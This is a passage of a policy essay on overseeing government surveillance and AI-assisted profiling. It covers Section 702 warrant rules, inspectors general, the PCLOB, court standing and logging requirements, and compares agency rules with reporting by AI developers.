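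California's law on licence-plate readers shows the value of detailed logs. It requires operators to record who searched the data, when, for what and why, and lets anyone harmed by a violation of the law sue. It also forbids police to share the data except with other public agencies. The state's attorney general interprets that exception as excluding federal agencies. In June 2025 CalMatters used such logs to report that southern California police had searched plate data for federal immigration agencies more than 100 times in a month.

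### The agencies' case against warrant rules

Intelligence officials say Section 702 is too valuable to put at risk. More than 60% of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on it, according to government figures that anoni.net cites. The director of national intelligence, the attorney general and the head of the CIA told Congress in November that a delay in restoring it could lead to the deaths of troops abroad and people at home.

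That is a strong argument for renewing Section 702 but a weaker one against a warrant rule. The 60% figure covers the whole programme, which targets foreigners, while the rule would affect only searches for Americans, of which the FBI made about 20 a day in 2025.

Officials argue more persuasively that investigators often search before they have the probable cause a warrant requires, to find out whether there is cause for suspicion. If a foreign hacker's messages mention an American company, for instance, the FBI may want to know quickly whether the company is a victim. An emergency exception would cover only some of these cases. The court that oversees foreign intelligence surveillance approves a few hundred individual surveillance orders a year, so it would also need more staff to handle thousands of requests.

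The Biden administration opposed the 2024 bill partly because it would have restricted American agencies' purchases of records that foreign governments and private companies could still buy. An American agency would then know less about Americans than a foreign rival or an advertiser does. But foreign governments and private companies cannot arrest or deport anyone in the United States, which is a good reason to apply stricter rules to the American government.

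Some people think the Pentagon needs no new rules. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, told Axios that existing policy on AI and autonomous weapons is sufficient. Emil Michael, who negotiated with Anthropic, said the Pentagon is "not the FBI" and has no wish to invade people's privacy. If so, a ban would barely affect its work. It would also bind his successors, who could otherwise change the policy without Congress's approval.

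### Oversight that does not depend on publication

An agency can keep a programme secret from the public and still have to explain it to someone.

Intelligence agencies must keep the House and Senate intelligence committees informed of their activities. Senate rules allow any senator to read the classified annex to the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*. But members who find a problem may be unable to describe it in public. In 2011 Senator Wyden warned that Americans would be "stunned" by the government's secret interpretation of a surveillance law, and the public did not learn what he meant until Edward Snowden revealed it two years later.

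**Inspectors general** can read an agency's contracts and logs without suing for them. They sometimes catch unlawful purchases, as the DHS inspector general did with location data. But they are vulnerable to dismissal by the president. Trump dismissed about 17 in January 2025, including the Pentagon's. A judge later ruled that the dismissals were unlawful but did not reinstate anyone.

The **Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board** was set up to review counterterrorism programmes and given access to classified material. Trump removed its three Democratic members in January 2025, leaving one member. The board needs three for a quorum and does not appear to have had one since. Even at full strength, it would have little authority over immigration enforcement or city policing, because its remit is counterterrorism.

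Courts can order an agency to stop, but only if someone brings a case. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to Section 702 because the plaintiffs could not show that the government was likely to intercept their messages. A person whom an agency has secretly profiled has the same difficulty. Criminal defendants have a better chance, because prosecutors sometimes have to disclose how they got their evidence. Agron Hasbajrami, for example, challenged the government's use of Section 702 in his terrorism case.

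These overseers would find abuses more easily if agencies had to keep good records. The federal AI inventories describe tools but do not count individual searches. Congress could require agencies to log each time they run a model over records about identifiable people. Each entry would show the data sources, the number of people, the legal basis and the model. Inspectors and committees could read the full log, and the agency could publish annual totals, as intelligence agencies already do for Section 702.

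### Agency rules and developer reporting compared

| | Rules for agencies | Reporting by developers |
|---|---|---|
| Small and open models | Covered | Mostly not covered |
| Enforcement | Courts, inspectors and exclusion of evidence | Fines by a state attorney general |
| Secret programmes | Cleared overseers can examine them | Developers often cannot see or disclose them |
| Who can act | Congress for federal agencies, states for their own police | States or Congress |

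The strongest reason to prefer rules for agencies is that they cover uses that developers can't report. If a police force profiles residents with a free model on its own computers, no developer can report on it, but a ban on buying location data would still apply. An agency also could not avoid the ban by changing suppliers.

Developer reporting is in one respect easier to enforce than surveillance rules, because a state attorney general can check whether a company has published a report, while a breach of a surveillance rule may stay hidden for years. A ban on buying data reduces this problem because purchases leave a financial trail. An agency's analysis of its own data leaves no such trail, so rules on that analysis need logs.

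The political prospects of these approaches are harder to judge. Warrant rules have supporters in both parties and have come within one vote of passing the House, but administrations of both parties have opposed them. Developer reporting on government customers has had few sponsors and no comparable test of support, though a state could adopt it without waiting for Congress. The approaches are also compatible. If a developer reported that dozens of police forces use its model to analyse personal records, an inspector would know where to start looking.

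### The test case

The strongest proposal for the test case is the ban on buying records, which the House passed in 2024. It would stop both the immigration agency and the city police from buying the phone-location records, directly or through the integrator, whichever model the product used. Neither could realistically get a warrant instead, because no judge could find probable cause for 10 million people. Both could still build less complete profiles of residents from licence-plate reads, public posts and records the government already holds, and the ban would not require either to tell the public about the profiles.
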